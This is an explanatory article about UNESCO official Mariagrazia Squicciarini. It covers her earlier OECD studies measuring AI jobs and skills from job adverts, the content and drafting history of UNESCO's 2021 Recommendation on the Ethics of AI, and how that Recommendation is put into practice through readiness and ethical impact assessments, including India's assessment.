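# Mariagrazia Squicciarini and the Implementation of UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI

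## Squicciarini's career and the 2021 Recommendation

Mariagrazia Squicciarini is an economist who works on the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI) at UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. As of February 2026, she was Chief of the Executive Office in UNESCO's Social and Human Sciences Sector, which is responsible for the ethics of science and technology. Before joining UNESCO, she spent more than ten years at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that produces economic statistics and policy advice, mostly for wealthy countries.

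Much of her public work at UNESCO concerns the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence ("the Recommendation"), which the agency's 193 member states adopted on 23 November 2021. It sets out ethical standards for AI and lists policies that governments should pursue to meet them.

### From innovation economics to UNESCO

Squicciarini earned her doctorate in economics at the University of Essex in Britain. The OECD's *Mariagrazia Squicciarini*, a speaker biography for a 2021 event, also lists earlier appointments at Essex, at VTT, Finland's technical research centre, and at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in Spain. Her first papers included studies of science parks, published in 2008 and 2009. One examined whether firms inside a park innovate more than firms outside it, and another used evidence from Finland.

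At the OECD, Squicciarini was Senior Economist and Head of Unit in the Directorate for Science, Technology and Innovation. According to the OECD, she was responsible for the Working Party on Industry Analysis, which develops indicators of innovation and economic performance, and oversaw the Microdata Lab, which combines many sets of detailed data for statistical work. She also chaired a taskforce that coordinates the statistics of intellectual property offices worldwide. These roles were about measurement, as are most of her publications. The most cited item in *Details about Mariagrazia Squicciarini*, her page on the economics research index EconPapers, is a 2013 paper on measuring patent quality, with 222 citations. From about 2015, more of the listed papers are about skills and the routine content of jobs. Between 2020 and 2023, the list includes seven OECD papers with AI in the title,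 some of which use sources such as trademarks and online job adverts to count AI companies and AI jobs.

Squicciarini moved from the OECD to UNESCO sometime between February 2021 and May 2022, but the exact date is uncertain. Her publication list does not help date the move more precisely, because EconPapers still lists the OECD as her workplace and the OECD published the last of the seven AI papers in 2023, after she had left.

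### What the Recommendation contains

The published edition of UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) has 141 numbered paragraphs after a long preamble. It covers systems that process data "in a way that resembles intelligent behaviour" throughout their life cycle, from research and design through use to dismantling. It gives no fixed definition of AI, on the grounds that any definition would have to change with the technology.

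The Recommendation first sets out four values: human rights and human dignity; a flourishing environment; diversity and inclusiveness; and peaceful, just and interconnected societies. It then lists ten principles that turn these values into more concrete demands.

| Principle | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| Proportionality and do no harm | An AI method should suit a legitimate aim and go no further than the aim requires. Nobody should use AI for mass surveillance or for social scoring, the rating of people by their behaviour. |
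| Safety and security | Those responsible should prevent both unintended harm and openings for attack. |
| Fairness and non-discrimination | Developers and users should keep biased outcomes to a minimum, and people who suffer them should have a remedy. |
| Sustainability | Assessment of social, cultural, economic and environmental effects should be continuous. |
| Privacy and data protection | Personal data need legal protection, and algorithmic systems need privacy impact assessments. |
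| Human oversight and determination | Responsibility must always rest with a person or a legal entity. As a rule, life and death decisions stay with humans. |
| Transparency and explainability | People should know when AI informs a decision about them, and should be able to learn the reasons and ask a member of staff to review it. |
| Responsibility and accountability | Audits, impact assessments and protection for whistle-blowers should be in place. |
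| Awareness and literacy | The public should have access to education about AI and data. |
| Multi-stakeholder and adaptive governance | Many groups should take part in governing AI, and states may regulate data within their territory. |

These demands can conflict. Full transparency about a system, for example, may expose private data or make the system easier to attack. The Recommendation acknowledges such conflicts but does not rank the values or the principles. It calls for them to be weighed case by case, and any limit on human rights must have a lawful basis and be reasonable, necessary and proportionate. Two governments could therefore settle the same conflict differently while both acting in line with the text.

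The longest part of the Recommendation concerns policy. Speakers give different numbers of policy areas, but UNESCO lists eleven in the text: ethical impact assessment; ethical governance and stewardship; data policy; development and international cooperation; environment and ecosystems; gender; culture; education and research; communication and information; economy and labour; and health and social well-being.

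Some of the policies are specific. Developers should test a system that may threaten human rights before putting it on the market. Public authorities should assess their own AI systems and prohibit uses that would violate the state's human rights obligations. Governments should not give AI systems legal personality, so that liability always falls on a person or organization. Users should be able to tell whether they are dealing with a living being or an AI system, and be able to ask for a human instead. A company from a country with ethical standards for AI should follow them when exporting to a country that has none.

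The Recommendation's policy area closest to Squicciarini's earlier research is economy and labour. This section calls on governments to assess AI's effect on labour markets, to be open about which skills are in demand, and to update school and university curricula to match. It also calls for retraining, and for a safety net for workers who cannot retrain. To follow this advice, a government would need the kind of data that she and her OECD colleagues collected from job adverts.

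Most of the Recommendation addresses states, but paragraph 49 gives two tasks to UNESCO. Because member states start from very different positions in law, technology, education and infrastructure, UNESCO undertook to create a Readiness Assessment Methodology (RAM) for countries to find out how prepared they are, and to support the development of an Ethical Impact Assessment (EIA), which examines a particular AI system. Paragraph 131 repeats both and adds a less well-known item, a method for judging, both in advance and afterwards, whether a country's policies on AI ethics work. The wording is firmer in paragraph 49, where UNESCO "will" develop the readiness method, than in paragraph 131, where it "can contribute" by doing so.

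### Legal status

The Recommendation is soft law, which means that states have agreed to it but no court or authority can enforce it against them. The operative sentence recommends that member states apply its provisions "on a voluntary basis", through legislation or other measures their constitutions allow. One interview article from 2025 mistakenly calls the Recommendation binding.

UNESCO's Constitution requires member states to report what they have done about the organisation's recommendations. The Recommendation's section on monitoring leaves evaluation to each state, "according to their specific conditions", with help from UNESCO. A government that does nothing can therefore expect some embarrassment but no penalty.

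Although the Recommendation is not binding, much of it rests on human rights treaties, which bind the states that have ratified them. Its final paragraph rules out any reading that would weaken those obligations. Governments can also make its principles binding by writing them into national law. In UN News' *How to develop 'ethical AI' and avoid potential dangers* (2024), Chile's science minister, Aisen Etcheverry, credited the Recommendation with helping her government think about regulation and said she hoped to present a bill to Congress the following month.

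### How the text came about

UNESCO's General Conference, the assembly of its member states, ordered the drafting of the Recommendation in November 2019. In March 2020 the Director-General appointed an Ad Hoc Expert Group to write it. The group met online because of the COVID-19 pandemic and had a first version by early May. UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) describes the consultation that followed between June and August: more than 800 responses to an online survey, regional meetings with over 500 participants, and public workshops with about 500 more. Together they produced over 50,000 comments. The experts revised their text in about a month, and UNESCO sent it to the member states in September 2020.

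The version adopted in November 2021 is more cautious than the experts' draft in several places. It recommends that states apply the provisions "on a voluntary basis", a phrase missing from the operative sentence of the draft. In the list of ethical issues, "dual use", the term for technology with both civilian and military applications, replaced the draft's last item, "weaponization". The experts had also wanted to make sure that commercial interests and economic competition were not the only guides for AI strategies and regulation. The final preamble drops the reference to commerce and states the aim that ethical principles should guide national strategies. A new clause limits the document to matters within UNESCO's mandate.

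All these changes came after the draft went to governments, so governments probably asked for at least some of them. The text may have had to be milder for so many states to agree on it unanimously.

Sources differ on the number of states. UN News and Schenker's *Interview Of The Week*, a profile in a technology newsletter, give 194. The higher figure probably includes the United States, which was not a UNESCO member in 2021 and rejoined in 2023.

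### Who did what

Gabriela Ramos is the person inside UNESCO most closely associated with the Recommendation. As Assistant Director-General for Social and Human Sciences, she headed the sector in which Squicciarini later worked. Schenker dates her leadership of the AI ethics initiative from July 2020 and credits her with launching the readiness programme. The expert group already had a first version of the Recommendation by July 2020, so Ramos joined a process that was under way and led it through the later consultation, the adoption and the first years of implementation.

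Specialist units did the daily work. The sector's bioethics section supported the expert group. Its chief, Dafna Feinholz, was also acting director of the Division of Research, Ethics and Inclusion, according to the Global Disability Fund's *Dafna Feinholz*. Irakli Khodeli, who headed the AI ethics unit in early 2024, told UN News that the discussion of ethical AI should include countries of the global south as well as the places where the large technology companies operate. In a submission to the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development, UNESCO names Lihui Xu as its contact for the Recommendation.

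Squicciarini's position differed from all of these. An executive office serves the head of a sector, and its chief works across the sector's whole portfolio. The AI, Data & Analytics Network's *Mariagrazia Squicciarini*, a conference biography in circulation by November 2024, states that she "supervises, coordinates, steers and helps advance" policy work. It lists AI ethics alongside youth, sport and anti-doping, inclusion, anti-racism and gender. It also gives her title as "Director a.i.", meaning acting director, but does not name the division.

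*Dr. Mariagrazia Squicciarini*, the Green Transition Forum's later biography for a 2025 conference, makes a stronger claim. It says she supports the Assistant Director-General, is the sector's focal point for the G7 and G20, and "leads research and policy relevant work" on the ethics of science and new technologies, particularly AI and neurotechnology.

Both descriptions come from event organisers, who usually print what a speaker's office sends them. Whole phrases about her research also appear in the OECD's 2021 biography of her, which suggests a common origin. The descriptions are good evidence of how she and UNESCO present her job, and weaker evidence of what she decided. They support saying that she has had a leading role in UNESCO's research and policy work on AI ethics, as one of several senior officials. The record does not support calling her the head of the AI ethics programme or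 an author of the Recommendation. She was still at the OECD five months after the experts' draft went to governments, and neither description mentions her taking part in the negotiations. If she joined UNESCO before November 2021, she may have helped in the final stage, but there is no evidence either way.

### UNESCO's leadership in 2026

Khaled El-Enany, an Egyptologist and former Egyptian minister of tourism and antiquities, became UNESCO's Director-General on 15 November 2025, according to the ITU's *Commissioner — Khaled El-Enany*. Smedley (2025) reports that he won 172 of 174 votes and succeeded Audrey Azoulay of France, who had led UNESCO since 2017. Ramos had also been a candidate for the post.

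By April 2026 Ramos's old position was vacant. MEXT's *ユネスコ事務局（本部）の組織* (2026), an organisation chart of UNESCO headquarters from Japan's education ministry, shows Lidia Brito of Mozambique covering both the social and the natural sciences while also heading the sector for Africa and external relations. The chart still has two separate science sectors, but a merger was already under way. UNESCO's *Assistant Director-General for Sciences* (2026), a vacancy notice with a closing date of 12 May, describes a single official running both programmes in one Sciences Sector.

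Abou Amani held that post on an acting basis in July 2026, according to the programme of UNESCO's *2026 Global Conference of the International Decade of Sciences for Sustainable Development* (2026). Ethics now belongs to a Division of Ethics, Research, and Technology, which also includes the section for basic sciences and engineering. UNESCO's advisory bodies on bioethics and the ethics of science have also moved to the new sector, where the United Nations' events calendar *Sciences Sector (SCS)* lists their September 2026 session. Squicciarini's last confirmed title refers to a sector that no longer exists separately, and it is unclear what post she has held since the merger.

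## How the OECD studies measured AI jobs and skills

Squicciarini's AI research at the OECD includes three linked studies from 2020 and 2021. The first listed terms that identify a text as being about AI. The second used the list to count AI job adverts, and the third examined which skills employers ask for together in those adverts. The adverts date from 2012 to 2019, before ChatGPT and similar systems came into wide use, so the figures are now historical.

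### AI in papers, software and patents

AI has no universally accepted definition, which makes it hard to measure. A paper in another discipline may use an AI method without calling it one, and a company may apply the label to a product that contains little AI. Stefano Baruffaldi and six co-authors, including Squicciarini, tried to address this problem in *Identifying and measuring developments in artificial intelligence* (2020). They used established methods to search records of scientific papers and patents. For open-source software, they collected their own data and analysed it with machine learning.

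The number of AI-related papers grew by 10% a year from 2005 to 2015 and by 23% a year from 2015 to 2018, according to a summary by ITIF (2020), a US technology think tank. The Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition (2020) reports that AI accounted for more than 2.3% of all inventions in 2017. "Neural networks" and "image processing" were the most frequent terms in the abstracts of AI patents. The contribution of inventors based in China had grown more than sixfold since the mid-2000s, to nearly 13%.

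The keyword list, which a range of experts had checked, was the most useful product for the later studies. Squicciarini and her colleagues reused it for other kinds of data. *The 5Ws of AI* (Squicciarini, 2021), a set of slides from February 2021, described how GlassAI, a company whose software reads websites in bulk, had used the keywords to find companies and universities active in AI. A shared list makes results from different sources easier to compare, but any gap in the list affects every study that uses it.

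### The two-skill rule

Squicciarini and Nachtigall (2021), in *Demand for AI skills in jobs*, applied the list to online job adverts from Canada, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States for 2012 to 2018. The adverts came from Burning Glass Technologies, a Boston company that collected them daily from thousands of websites. Its software extracted the skills in each advert and put them into standard wording, and the two economists searched those skills for four types of keyword:

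- general terms, such as "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning"
- approaches, such as "neural network", "decision trees" and "deep learning"
- applications, such as "computer vision", "robotics" and "text mining"
- software, such as TensorFlow, Keras and the programming language Python.

Experts at the UK's business department supplied extra names for the software group.

Under their definition, a job is AI-related if its advert asks for at least two AI-related skills from different concepts or methods, and no more than one of the two may be software. Closely related keywords, such as "neural networks" and "convolutional neural networks" (a type of neural network often used on images), count as one skill.

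Two invented adverts show how the rule works. In the first, a warehouse company wants a technician who knows Python and robotics to keep its conveyor robots running. The advert counts as an AI-related job because Python is a software keyword and robotics is an application. In the second, a bank wants someone to build neural networks that detect fraud, with experience in neural networks, convolutional neural networks, logistic regression and data science. This advert does not count because the first two skills are treated as one and the others are not on the list, although logistic regression is a common machine-learning technique.

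Most readers would probably say the bank's job involves more AI than the technician's. Squicciarini and Nachtigall acknowledge both kinds of error, noting that robotics does not always rely on AI and that leaving out terms such as logistic regression misses some AI jobs. They accepted this because they wanted a cautious estimate, near the lower bound of the true number.

If the bank advertised in 2026 for someone to build customer-service agents on a large language model, and named no older technique, the advert might contain none of the keywords, so the rule could miss it. The rule also misses people who work on AI without specialist skills. *Skill needs and policies in the age of artificial intelligence* (Lassebie, 2023) cites OECD surveys of finance and manufacturing firms in which 10% of the workers who develop or maintain AI had no specialised AI skills. Some of these workers may, for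 example, correct a system's outputs or prepare its training material.

### How much the rule matters

Squicciarini and Nachtigall tested the two-skill rule by relaxing it. With two AI skills required, they found 149,809 AI-related adverts in the United States in 2018, about 0.5% of all US adverts in the data. With only one required, they found 731,009. The gap was wider in earlier years. In the UK in 2012, they found 14 times as many adverts with one skill required as with two. Python accounted for the largest share of the extra adverts, and many of those employers probably wanted a programmer for work unrelated to AI. Requiring three AI skills would have halved the 2018 total.

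Measured growth also depends on how many AI skills an advert must mention to be counted. Between 2012 and 2018, the number of US adverts with two or more AI skills rose almost eightfold, while the number with at least one rose about three and a half times.

The UK figures show the trend by year and for the three largest occupational groups:

| Year | All adverts (millions) | AI-related adverts | Share of all adverts | Professionals | Technicians | Managers |
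|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 5.7 | 3,647 | 0.06% | 3,163 | 251 | 112 |
| 2013 | 6.7 | 4,745 | 0.07% | 4,150 | 358 | 92 |
| 2014 | 6.1 | 5,300 | 0.09% | 4,530 | 361 | 124 |
| 2015 | 7.8 | 10,839 | 0.14% | 9,406 | 657 | 359 |
| 2016 | 8.6 | 15,794 | 0.18% | 13,554 | 1,068 | 417 |
| 2017 | 9.4 | 28,181 | 0.30% | 23,751 | 1,987 | 1,118 |
| 2018 | 8.1 | 27,704 | 0.34% | 22,982 | 2,221 | 1,317 |

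The small drop in 2018 is misleading because that year's data do not include December. The share of adverts that were AI-related kept rising. Professionals, a group that includes software developers, made up more than four-fifths of the 2018 total, but adverts for managers grew faster, from 112 to 1,317. Adverts for plant and machine operators, a less expected source of demand, rose from one in 2012 to 122 in 2018.

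The study also looked for "bursts", sudden rises in demand for a skill compared with its own past and with other AI skills. Demand for cluster analysis, a way of sorting data into groups, showed a burst in all four countries between 2012 and 2016. Bursts for deep-learning software such as Keras and TensorFlow followed in 2017 and 2018. Some bursts were based on very few mentions, such as the ten in the US for a Google machine-learning platform. Software release dates also affect when bursts appear, since employers could hardly have asked for TensorFlow before it came out at the end of 2015.

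### What job adverts leave out

The number of job adverts can differ from the number of hires, because an employer may fill several posts from one advert or none, and a company that recruits a professor it met at a conference may never advertise. Squicciarini and Nachtigall cite an estimate that online adverts captured 60 to 70% of US job openings in 2013, with skilled jobs over-represented. Burning Glass also said that it had widened its coverage over time, which inflates growth in the raw counts, so AI jobs' share of all adverts is a safer guide.

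In the UK data for 2018, 63% of adverts also did not identify the employer, and 45% still had no sector after the two economists had filled in what they could. They found that information and communication, finance, and professional services had the most AI jobs in all four countries. That finding is plausible, but the exact proportions are less certain.

The OECD has a method for weighting the adverts to match each country's actual employment by occupation. Squicciarini and Nachtigall chose not to apply it because they assumed that employers post nearly all AI jobs online. That seems reasonable for software engineers, but it is harder to defend for a factory that trains its existing staff to work with a new system, because the factory doesn't advertise for those skills.

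### Skill bundles

The third study, *The human capital behind AI* (Samek, Squicciarini and Cammeraat, 2021), examined which skills a single worker needs to combine, which a list of popular skills cannot show. It compared US and UK job adverts from 2013 to 2015 with adverts from 2017 to 2019. The researchers looked for skill bundles, which are groups of skills that employers tend to ask for in the same advert.

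To find the bundles, they drew networks in which each skill is a point and a line joins two skills if their correlation is above 0.1, where 0 means no association and 1 means the two always appear together. Samek (2021) showed early versions of these networks at an OECD conference in February 2021, in a talk with the same title as the paper.

That is a fairly low bar. For items that are simply present or absent, the usual formula is:

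correlation = (P(A and B) − P(A) × P(B)) ÷ √(P(A) × (1 − P(A)) × P(B) × (1 − P(B)))

Here P(A) is the share of adverts that list skill A, and P(A and B) is the share that list both skills. If 100 out of 1,000 adverts list robotics and 100 list motion planning, about 10 would list both by chance. The correlation reaches the 0.1 threshold when 19 do. For two very common skills, each in 500 adverts, about 250 would list both by chance, and the correlation reaches the threshold at 275. A line in the network therefore means that two skills appear together more often than expected by chance, though many employers may still ask for one without the other.

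In the US network for 2017 to 2019, Samek distinguished four bundles of AI skills: the core methods that advance AI itself, applications, robotics, and software and other skills that support programming. Neural networks are at the centre, with links across the bundles.

According to Samek and colleagues, the skills for developing AI and the skills for applying it became more closely related between the two periods, linked by neural networks. This fits the second study, where deep learning, which relies on neural networks, began to grow rapidly in 2017 and 2018. A likely explanation is that one family of methods had come to serve many uses, so employers who wanted an image-recognition product and employers who wanted a new algorithm were looking for some of the same knowledge.

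The paper describes Python and machine learning as "must-haves", skills that employers want in AI workers of all kinds. The counts in the second study support this. Across its four countries in 2018, Python appeared more than 130,000 times and machine learning more than 120,000 times in about 186,000 AI-related adverts, while the next eight skills had between 45,000 and 65,000 mentions each. Both skills are common in AI work, but the counts exaggerate their lead because both terms are on the keyword list, so an advert that mentions either is already halfway to meeting the criteria for inclusion.

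Samek and colleagues also mapped the 50 most common skills in AI-related adverts as a network, including skills not specific to AI. Most are general tools, such as the programming languages R and Java. Python and the database query language SQL are at the centre of the network. Around them, they found bundles of skills for programming, managing large data sets and data analysis. The main results held in both countries and both periods, with differences between occupations and industries.

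Socio-emotional skills, such as communication and teamwork, had a growing role in these networks. The second study had found the same trend, and more demand for creativity and problem solving. Adverts are a poor measure of such skills because employers often take them for granted. The World Economic Forum's *New Economy Skills* (2025) reports that only 72% of US adverts mention any "human-centric" skill, and only 44% of those in supply chain and transport do. A rise in mentions could therefore mean that the work had changed, or that employers had begun to list skills they had always expected.

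### Demand for AI skills since 2019

The OECD's *Emerging trends in AI skill demand across 14 OECD countries* (2023) shows that AI-related vacancies grew rapidly between 2019 and 2022 but still made up less than 1% of all adverts. Machine learning remained the skill most in demand. According to the OECD's *The human behind the machine* (2023), virtually no vacancy in 2022 explicitly gave priority to ethical or responsible AI, the subject Squicciarini had by then moved on to.

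*How AI reshapes skill demand in European firms* (2026), a policy brief from the Luxembourg research institute LISER, draws on more than 75 million job adverts from Belgium, France, Germany and Luxembourg. Vacancies requiring AI skills rose by 29% between 2018 and 2023. This growth is much slower than in the earlier British and American figures, but the countries, years and definitions all differ, so the comparison does not prove that growth slowed.

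Industry definitions have also changed. *Emerging skills in AI jobs* (Magrini, 2026), an analysis for the job-data company Lightcast, counts an advert as an AI job if it includes at least one skill from a list of more than 400. Whether this rule is looser than the OECD's depends largely on how the list treats general tools such as Python. Joining the two sets of figures into one trend would be a mistake.

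Workers with advanced AI expertise still make up only about 1% of the workforce, according to a summary of the OECD's report *Skills in the AI Age* by MDIA, Malta's digital innovation authority. MLex's *Governments must help workers better adapt to changes in AI age* (2026) dates the report to 8 July 2026. Many more people now use AI in their jobs without building it, and the two-skill rule was never meant to count them. *AI skills wanted* (2026), a book chapter based on international job adverts, describes a rapid rise in demand for general AI literacy as well as for technical skills. eTrade for all's *Old skills, new technologies*, which discusses vacancies from seven countries including Brazil, Egypt and South Africa, argues that preparing the broader workforce to work alongside AI is a bigger challenge than training experts.

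The evidence on socio-emotional skills has become less clear. LISER found that employers increasingly combined AI skills with judgement, decision-making and leadership. The OECD's *Artificial intelligence and the changing demand for skills in the labour market* (2024) also reports that, in the occupations most exposed to AI, the share of vacancies asking for at least one emotional, cognitive or digital skill rose by 8 percentage points. But its data on individual workplaces over time show that demand for these skills was beginning to fall in those most exposed to AI. The workplace comparison is better suited to isolating the effect of AI, since an occupation can change for many other reasons. The growing demand for human skills that Squicciarini and her co-authors observed up to 2019 may therefore not last in the workplaces that AI changes most.

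## How UNESCO puts the Recommendation into practice

UNESCO carries out the Recommendation mainly through two long questionnaires, the Readiness Assessment Methodology (RAM) for countries and the Ethical Impact Assessment (EIA) for individual AI systems. One RAM indicator, the share of job vacancies that require AI skills, has a small link to Squicciarini's earlier research. However, UNESCO refers assessors to Stanford University's AI Index for that figure, and it is unclear whether she helped choose the indicator.

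### How a readiness assessment works

UNESCO's *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023) contains the questions and a model work plan, which each country can adapt to its circumstances and budget:

1. A government asks for an assessment, or UNESCO's headquarters and field offices choose a country after consulting each other.
2. UNESCO seeks the support of senior politicians, so that ministries will cooperate, and sets up a national team. Ideally the team includes UNESCO staff, the ministry in charge of AI, other ministries, academics, civil society and the private sector.
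3. At a launch event, UNESCO trains the team and agrees a plan with it.
4. The team collects the answers with the help of a consultant. It may hold a workshop halfway through to deal with missing data.
5. At a closing workshop, a wider group comments on the draft report, and UNESCO introduces the EIA.
6. UNESCO publishes the report with a roadmap, drawn up in consultation with the country, of the institutions it needs to build or strengthen. The government can ask for a new assessment later.

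The consultant's role is not entirely clear. In the main text, an independent consultant or research organisation conducts the assessment with the team's support. In the annex, a consultant "could be hired" to coordinate the team and combine its answers, which would give the consultant less independence than writing the answers themselves. The annex adds that one person might cover several countries if money is short.

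The first few questions are general and cover who governs AI in the country and what hinders regulation. The rest fall into five dimensions.

| Dimension | Main subjects | Sample indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Legal and regulatory | AI strategy and law, data protection, public purchasing, redress | Does the national AI strategy have a budget? Can people use freedom of information law to ask how public bodies use AI? |
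| Social and cultural | Equality, public trust, environment, health, culture | Gender gap in internet use; whether online material exists for training AI in indigenous languages |
| Scientific and educational | Research, teaching, public access to courses | Publications on AI ethics per capita; whether the general public can take courses on AI ethics |
| Economic | Labour market, company spending, investment | Share of vacancies requiring AI skills; whether companies buy AI services at home or abroad |
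| Technical and infrastructural | Connectivity, standards, computing, official statistics | Share of the population with electricity; distance to the nearest data centre |

Many of the numbers come from public databases, so UNESCO can fill them in beforehand, but the policy questions take more work. In the RAM, a question about whether a country has a certain law or strategy is usually followed by one about whether anyone has assessed how well it works. This follow-up appears more than twenty times and is probably the most useful part of the questionnaire, because without it a data protection law that nobody enforces would count the same as an effective one.

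Some other indicators are weaker. One is the number per capita of "Kaggle grandmasters", people with the top rank on a website for data science competitions. A very small country could do well on it with a single grandmaster. Another is company spending in "SIC 62", an industry code defined in a footnote as securities and commodity brokers. A few lines later, the same code stands for computer programming. The American and British classifications use 62 for different industries, and UNESCO seems to have mixed them up.

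UNESCO does not combine the answers into an overall score and says it does not want to rank countries. Rankings can mislead. Telecom Live's *India's AI ambition risks outrunning its readiness* contrasts two indices published within weeks of each other. Oxford Insights placed India 27th in the world for government readiness, while Stanford placed it in the top three for the strength of its AI sector. Both could be right, because they measure different things. Without a score, though, it is harder to tell whether a country has improved.

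Around June 2025, ten countries had finished an assessment and 72 had one under way, according to The Mainstream's *India Undergoes AI Readiness Review Using UNESCO's Global Framework*. At least two more have finished since. UNDP's *Bangladesh Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2025) came out in November 2025, and India's report followed in February 2026. Others have started, including Kazakhstan, as AI Spectrum India's *Kazakhstan launches UNESCO's AI Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2026) reported in May. The totals for late 2026 are uncertain.

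### India's assessment

UNESCO's regional office for South Asia carried out the Indian assessment with the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology. The law firm Ikigai Law was the implementing partner. The ministry shared responsibility for assessing India's AI policy while also being in charge of much of it, including the IndiaAI Mission, a programme with more than 100 billion rupees of funding that pays for computing power, data sets, training and start-ups.

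Nagaland Tribune's *UNESCO and MeitY host stakeholder consultation on AI Readiness Assessment Methodology (RAM)* (2025) describes the second of five consultations, held in Bengaluru on 16 and 17 January 2025. The second day was for start-ups. Squicciarini spoke there about the purpose of the RAM, describing it as a snapshot of a country's infrastructure, legislation and main actors, much as she had at a conference in Geneva eight months earlier.

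Das (2025) also interviewed her about the project in *UNESCO's Ethical AI Blueprint*. The article mentions a panel with Assam state government officials, which suggests that the panel was part of the fourth consultation, held in the Assamese city of Guwahati. Digital India's *The 4th Stakeholder Consultation on AI Readiness Assessment Methodology (RAM) in India* (2025) dates that meeting to 9 May, five days before the article appeared. It is unclear whether she attended.

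The last consultation, in New Delhi on 3 June, drew more than 200 experts. According to the Press Information Bureau's *UNESCO and MeitY Host the 5th Stakeholder Consultation on AI Readiness Assessment* (2025), they split into groups on governance, infrastructure, workforce readiness and the use of AI in different sectors, with a separate group on young people.

UNESCO and the ministry launched the report on 16 February 2026 at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. More than 600 people had contributed to it over eighteen months, according to UNESCO (2026). At the launch, Squicciarini moderated a conversation with Vilas Dhar, head of the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, which had supported the report.

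Two headline findings are that India has 16% of the world's AI talent and has filed more than 86,000 AI patents since 2010. Both look less remarkable relative to India's population. India has more than a sixth of the world's people, so 16% of the talent is slightly below its share. The RAM's own indicator is patents granted per capita, which is a stricter measure than total filings.

The report also identifies problems. Smaller cities have yet to benefit fully from the government's computing schemes, as Outlook Business' *Tier II and III cities lag in AI awareness and access* reports. Better planning is needed so that AI does not widen inequality, particularly among informal workers. UNESCO lists eight recommendations:

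- a review of risks and laws across sectors
- guidelines that help developers and users of AI apply ethical principles
- closer coordination between the central government and the states
- wider access to good data through AIKosh, a government platform
- measures to build public trust, including in how the state buys AI
- preparation of the workforce
- attention to the environment when planning AI infrastructure
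- more diversity among AI workers and researchers.

The workforce proposal is the most detailed. Outlook Business' *AI Report Flags Job Disruption Risks, Recommends National Workforce Transition Platform* describes a national platform that would identify jobs at risk and new AI roles, then direct workers to training, certificates and financial support. It would start with manufacturing, logistics and gig work.

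S. Krishnan, the ministry's most senior civil servant, said the report would help inform India's AI policy. But the main policy document, the India AI Governance Guidelines, already existed. The Wire's *Green Light for AI, Orange for Rights* dates its release to 5 November 2025, three months before the report. The guidelines set up an AI Governance Group, an expert committee and an AI Safety Institute, according to the Press Information Bureau. The consultations had ended when the guidelines came out and may have influenced them, but the finished report could not have. It is unclear whether the report led to any later policy.

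### The Ethical Impact Assessment

The RAM can show that a government has no rules for buying AI, and the EIA is for officials who have to buy a system without such rules. UNESCO's *Ethical Impact Assessment* (2023) is primarily for public purchasing teams and secondarily for companies, although an early UNESCO flyer described it as a tool for developers. UNESCO recommends starting the assessment at the design stage and returning to the answers regularly after the system is in use.

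In a hypothetical case, a city wants software that flags suspicious housing benefit claims for staff to investigate. The team first answers scoping questions about the system's purpose, its users, and whether the people affected can opt out or challenge a result. It also records whether the supplier built on a ready-made model, since the city would inherit any bias in that model.

Next, the team has to justify using AI at all and consider whether the city could find as many false claims with random checks or a simpler program. The team must also rule out social scoring and mass surveillance, and ask whether somebody else could adapt the system for either purpose. For example, another department could combine the fraud scores with its own records and begin rating residents in general.

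In the last part of the scoping, the team names who has the final say and considers which points of view it lacks. It then plans how to consult those affected, including whoever has "the least power to influence" the system, probably the claimants in this case.

The second half of the EIA goes through the Recommendation's principles. It has seven sections for ten principles because two belong to the scoping stage and UNESCO treats transparency and accountability together. In the fairness section, UNESCO asks whether anyone has tested the algorithm on different groups, including people who belong to several, and whether its accuracy differed between groups.

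The team also lists the good and bad effects the system could have under each principle. Suppose the software often flags people who fill in the form in a second language, which delays their payments. The team rates how likely the harm is and how serious, from moderate to catastrophic. It records who would suffer, for how long, and how far the city could remedy the harm.

The team then plans redress. It decides which cases would make the city switch the system off at once and which would lead to an investigation. For cases that would be investigated, it has to state and justify how long redress would take. A family that cannot pay its rent needs the money within days, so a remedy that takes six months would be of little use. Finally, the team explains how it would prevent the same harm from happening again.

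A purchasing team can't answer all of this alone. If the city doesn't own the data and doesn't yet know what the system will look like, UNESCO suggests that it complete the early sections and send most of the others to bidders. The city can then consider their answers when it chooses a supplier. This gives the city information it might not otherwise get, but bidders have a reason to play down risks, so the city needs someone who can check what they write. UNESCO encourages but does not require the city to publish the completed assessment, which would let outsiders check it too.

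### Companies and the VASA-1 question

At the Geneva session she chaired on 29 May 2024, Squicciarini described how UNESCO was adapting the EIA for companies. Digital Watch's *WSIS Action Line C10* (2024), an automatically generated transcript, records her remarks. She said UNESCO was working with a Business Council, which was to help find a way to apply the Recommendation inside companies. Microsoft and the Spanish telecoms company Telefónica led the council, and its members included LG and Mastercard.

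She involved private companies because, she argued, they develop most AI and nobody can steer the technology without them. They also need a different procedure than governments do. A large company may have hundreds of products with AI in development or use at once, and checking them afterwards would not work, especially once they were on the market.

She left open whether the company version should be "risk-based", with closer checks on more dangerous products. Ashutosh Chadha, Microsoft's representative on the panel, had just argued for that approach. A risk-based version would make the work manageable, since few companies could complete the full EIA for every product. But it would also let a company avoid much of the assessment by deciding that a product was low-risk.

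Near the end, a member of the audience asked how UNESCO could work with Microsoft while the company was developing VASA-1, a tool that makes a realistic talking face from one photograph and a short recording of speech. The questioner said that Microsoft was about to release the tool and that it made lying easier. Squicciarini passed the question to Chadha, who neither confirmed nor denied a planned release. He said that bad actors would use such technology anyway and that developers had to build in safeguards, such as those that had stopped an image generator from drawing a woman slapping a boy. He admitted that the safeguards might not work at first.

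The question was what UNESCO would do if a company that led its Business Council released a harmful product, but Chadha's answer was about Microsoft's safeguards. Squicciarini did not return to the question, possibly because the session had only minutes left, and it remained unanswered. The EIA would have been relevant because it covers whether a system could affect fundamental rights and what would justify stopping it.

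### Experts, the Observatory and the forums

Several other UNESCO initiatives support the two tools. AI Ethics Experts Without Borders is a pool of specialists whom UNESCO can send to help with an assessment, particularly in developing countries. UNESCO publishes the finished country reports on its Global AI Ethics and Governance Observatory website. It also has networks of universities and of women working on AI ethics.

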